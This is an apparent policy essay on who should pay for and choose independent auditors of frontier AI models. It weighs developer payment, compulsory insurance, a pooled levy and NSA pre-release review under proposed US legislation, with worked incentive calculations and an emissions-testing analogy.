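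Trahan published an outline on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that the outlined proposal would expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards. That would meet Fathom's request for earlier action.

Her outline would also change the bill's effect on the Illinois audit. The July bill would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on AI developers for catastrophic risk. Her revision would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A developer could then need both a state and a federal audit, unless one report satisfied both.

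### The case for competing verifiers

The idea of IVOs comes largely from Gillian Hadfield's work on regulatory markets. In her scheme, the government sets the level of safety it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it, and developers must buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball has proposed a similar system of "private governance", which Fathom turned into a model law. Supporters argue that officials understand AI less well than developers do, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date.

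Fathom, a non-profit that says it takes no donations from corporations, argues that competing verifiers would improve their methods and that the government could remove those whose work failed in practice. Its argument is strongest on methods, because nobody yet knows the best way to examine a frontier model, and several organisations trying different methods should learn faster than a single agency using one.

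AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law & AI republished, objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, which would give verifiers a financial reason to lower their standards. The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would risk their own money if they misjudged a developer. It says SB 813 failed, but Newsom signed a version shortly afterwards, without the protection from lawsuits that the essay criticises.

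Whether the threat of losing a licence can outweigh the wish to keep a client depends on a few quantities. Let W be the future profit from one client and V the future profit from all the verifier's clients. A strict report raises the chance of losing the client by s, and a lenient one raises the chance of losing the licence by r. Strictness pays if

rV > sW.

If the verifier has n equally valuable clients, V equals nW, so r must be greater than s/n. With four clients and s at 20%, r must be above 5%. If a lenient assessment comes to light only through a catastrophe with a 0.5% chance, r is far too low to deter leniency. If Commerce repeats one assessment in five, detects half of the lenient ones it repeats and revokes those verifiers' licences, r is 10% and the verifier does better by being strict.

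More competition among verifiers can weaken the threat of losing the licence. Suppose new verifiers enter the market, leaving each with two clients instead of four, and s rises to 40% because developers can replace a strict verifier more easily. Then r must be above 20%, four times as high as before, so a 10% chance of losing the licence is no longer enough.

### Competition among emissions-testing stations

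Car owners in New York State choose which private station tests their vehicle's emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studies how local competition affects leniency by comparing pass rates at stations with more and fewer competitors nearby. It uses records of 28 million tests at more than 11,000 stations.

Stations with more local competitors passed vehicles much more often and were more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed. New stations also seem to have been lenient to attract their first customers. The study was observational, so other differences between areas with many stations and areas with few could explain part of the pattern. But the loss of customers after a failed test is what one would expect if owners were looking for a station that would pass their vehicles.

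The evidence weakens the claim that competition alone makes verifiers more rigorous. Drivers who can choose their station want a pass, so stations compete to provide one. The evidence also suggests that new entrants may not be a sign of a healthy market. A new IVO with no clients might be tempted to win its first by being lenient, as the new stations apparently were.

AI verification differs from car inspection. New York restricted what stations could charge, which left leniency as one of the few ways to compete. IVOs could also compete on price, though a verifier that charges less may also do less work. A developer may want a respected verifier to reassure business customers, whereas a driver gains nothing from a station's reputation for strictness. On the other hand, a station risks only a tiny part of its income when it fails a car, while an IVO with four clients risks a quarter of its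 income when it fails one of them.

Competition is more likely to help if verifiers compete to impress someone other than the developer. Commerce could, for example, have a second IVO try to reproduce a sample of each verifier's findings and publish how often it succeeded. Verifiers would then have a reason to be accurate, especially if Commerce or an insurer used the results to decide who got the next job.

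### Four possible payers

Each payer has its own reasons for wanting a system examined. The table shows where auditing effort would tend to go if the payer, or the managers of its fund, chose the auditor and the law set no other priorities.

| Payer | Examined most | Examined least |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Products whose buyers want proof of safety | Internal systems and those likely to fail |
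| Insurer | Systems likely to cause frequent, traceable claims | Systems whose main danger is a rare catastrophe or a harm no court could trace |
| Pooled levy | Systems that the fund's managers think riskiest | Systems they do not know about and developers outside the levy |
| Government | Systems useful for weapons or cyberattacks, before release | Systems with mainly commercial or social harms |

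A law can change these priorities. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would make IVOs examine internal systems even if developers paid them. Developer payment is also the easiest funding method to set up, because it needs neither a tax nor a public budget. But it would give verifiers the least reason to look beyond the minimum, because extra tests cost the client money and may produce bad news.

The party that pays for an auditor also doesn't have to be the one that chooses it. The government could assign an IVO and bill the developer. The IVO would no longer depend on the developer for its next contract, and taxpayers would not have to fund the work. The developer could still dispute the size of the bill, so the regulator would have to set the fee or approve it in advance.

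### What an insurer would look for

An insurer that will have to pay for an accident has good reason to prevent it, and to avoid a lenient auditor. But it cares only about losses that it might have to cover. If an audit lowers the yearly chance of a loss L by d, and the policy pays at most M, the insurer's expected saving is

d × min(L, M),

where min(L, M) is the smaller of the two amounts. The table applies this to two invented systems, each with a policy limit of $1 billion and an audit that costs $3 million.

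| | Frequent moderate harm | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if it happens | $200 million | $100 billion |
| Yearly chance without an audit | 5% | 0.2% |
| Yearly chance with an audit | 3% | 0.1% |
| Expected saving to society | $4 million | $100 million |
| Expected saving to the insurer | $4 million | $1 million |

The insurer would pay for the first audit but not the second, although the second would do 25 times as much good. Compulsory insurance with a low limit could therefore steer auditors away from the catastrophic risks the FRONTIER Act is meant to address.

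If the policy had a limit of $10 billion, the second audit would save the insurer $10 million and be worth buying. But the insurer would have to be able to pay a $10 billion claim, and few insurers could take on that risk alone. A $100 billion loss might bankrupt the insurer before it had paid every victim.

American nuclear power offers a partial solution. Each site carries about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in safety at the others' plants. AI has far fewer companies to share a loss. If seven developers each contributed $1 billion, the $7 billion total would be enough to make them want one another audited, but it would cover only 7% of a $100 billion catastrophe.

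Insurers would also struggle to price rare catastrophes, because they usually set premiums from past claims and nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. If one expert puts the yearly chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, the expected yearly cost of a $1 billion policy is $10 million by the first estimate and $100,000 by the second. An insurer might charge the higher price, refuse to sell or exclude catastrophes from the policy. A law could forbid such exclusions, but then some developers might not find an insurer.

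To improve its estimate, an insurer would need the same specialists that IVOs and government institutes want to hire. It could also decide that charging a high premium and examining little was cheaper than a careful audit. Insurance seems best suited to harms that occur often enough to price and that courts can trace to one system. For the rarest and largest losses, audits would need another source of money besides insurance.

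### A pooled levy

Under a levy, all developers pay into a common fund, and its managers choose and pay the auditors. Developers still bear the cost, but they can't reward or punish an auditor by changing its fee or hiring another. Gujarat's reformed audits worked this way, except that research grants supplied the money.

The sums are small for the companies involved. One level 3 audit a year at each of seven developers would cost $21 million, at $3 million per audit. A developer at the bottom of the very large tier has average annual revenue of about $1.7 billion, so an equal share of $3 million would be about 0.2% of that. The fund could also pay for repeats of earlier audits, which a developer has no reason to buy.

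If the managers spent the same amount on each developer, they would repeat the Illinois rule of one audit per company. If they divided the money by risk, they could spend $9 million on one developer and $2 million on each of the other six for the same total. The developers that paid most might object that others were being audited too lightly, or that they were paying for stricter audits of themselves. A law that let managers set priorities by risk, regardless of who had contributed most, would help them resist such complaints.

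The managers could still choose badly. If Congress judged them by the number of completed audits, they would have reason to prefer cheap ones, as any inspecting body with a quota does. They would also know little about developers that paid nothing into the fund, such as one below the thresholds or a foreign company whose models Americans download for free. The levy could pay for some examinations of such models, but only if the law let the fund spend money on companies that do not contribute.

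### Government review before release

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to review powerful models itself. He and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before releasing them or deploying substantial modifications. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

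The NSA would have 30 days for a review and could extend it by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, which gives the review more force than an IVO's assessment under the July version of the FRONTIER Act. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, by contrast, provides only for voluntary government access.

Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He has a point about clearances, because someone who knows secret attack methods can run tests that a private evaluator could not design. His capacity argument is weaker, since the NSA would need many of the same skills and would have to hire from the same market or train its own staff.

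The deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but it could let some models through unexamined, because a developer may release its model if the government does not finish in time. Suppose the NSA has three teams and each review takes a team 30 days. If seven developers submit models on the same day, the teams would finish three by day 30 and six by day 60. The seventh would reach its deadline, even with an extension, before anyone had started on it. If the NSA took the models in order of arrival, the one it missed could be the most dangerous. A quick check of all seven in the first few days would help the NSA decide which to examine first.

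Public money also doesn't guarantee thorough reviews. The IRS pays its own auditors and still cut its most demanding work when it ran short of trained staff. An understaffed NSA could likewise finish every review on time by running only a few standard tests. And because the NSA would review a model before release, someone else would have to examine how the model behaves once millions of people are using it.
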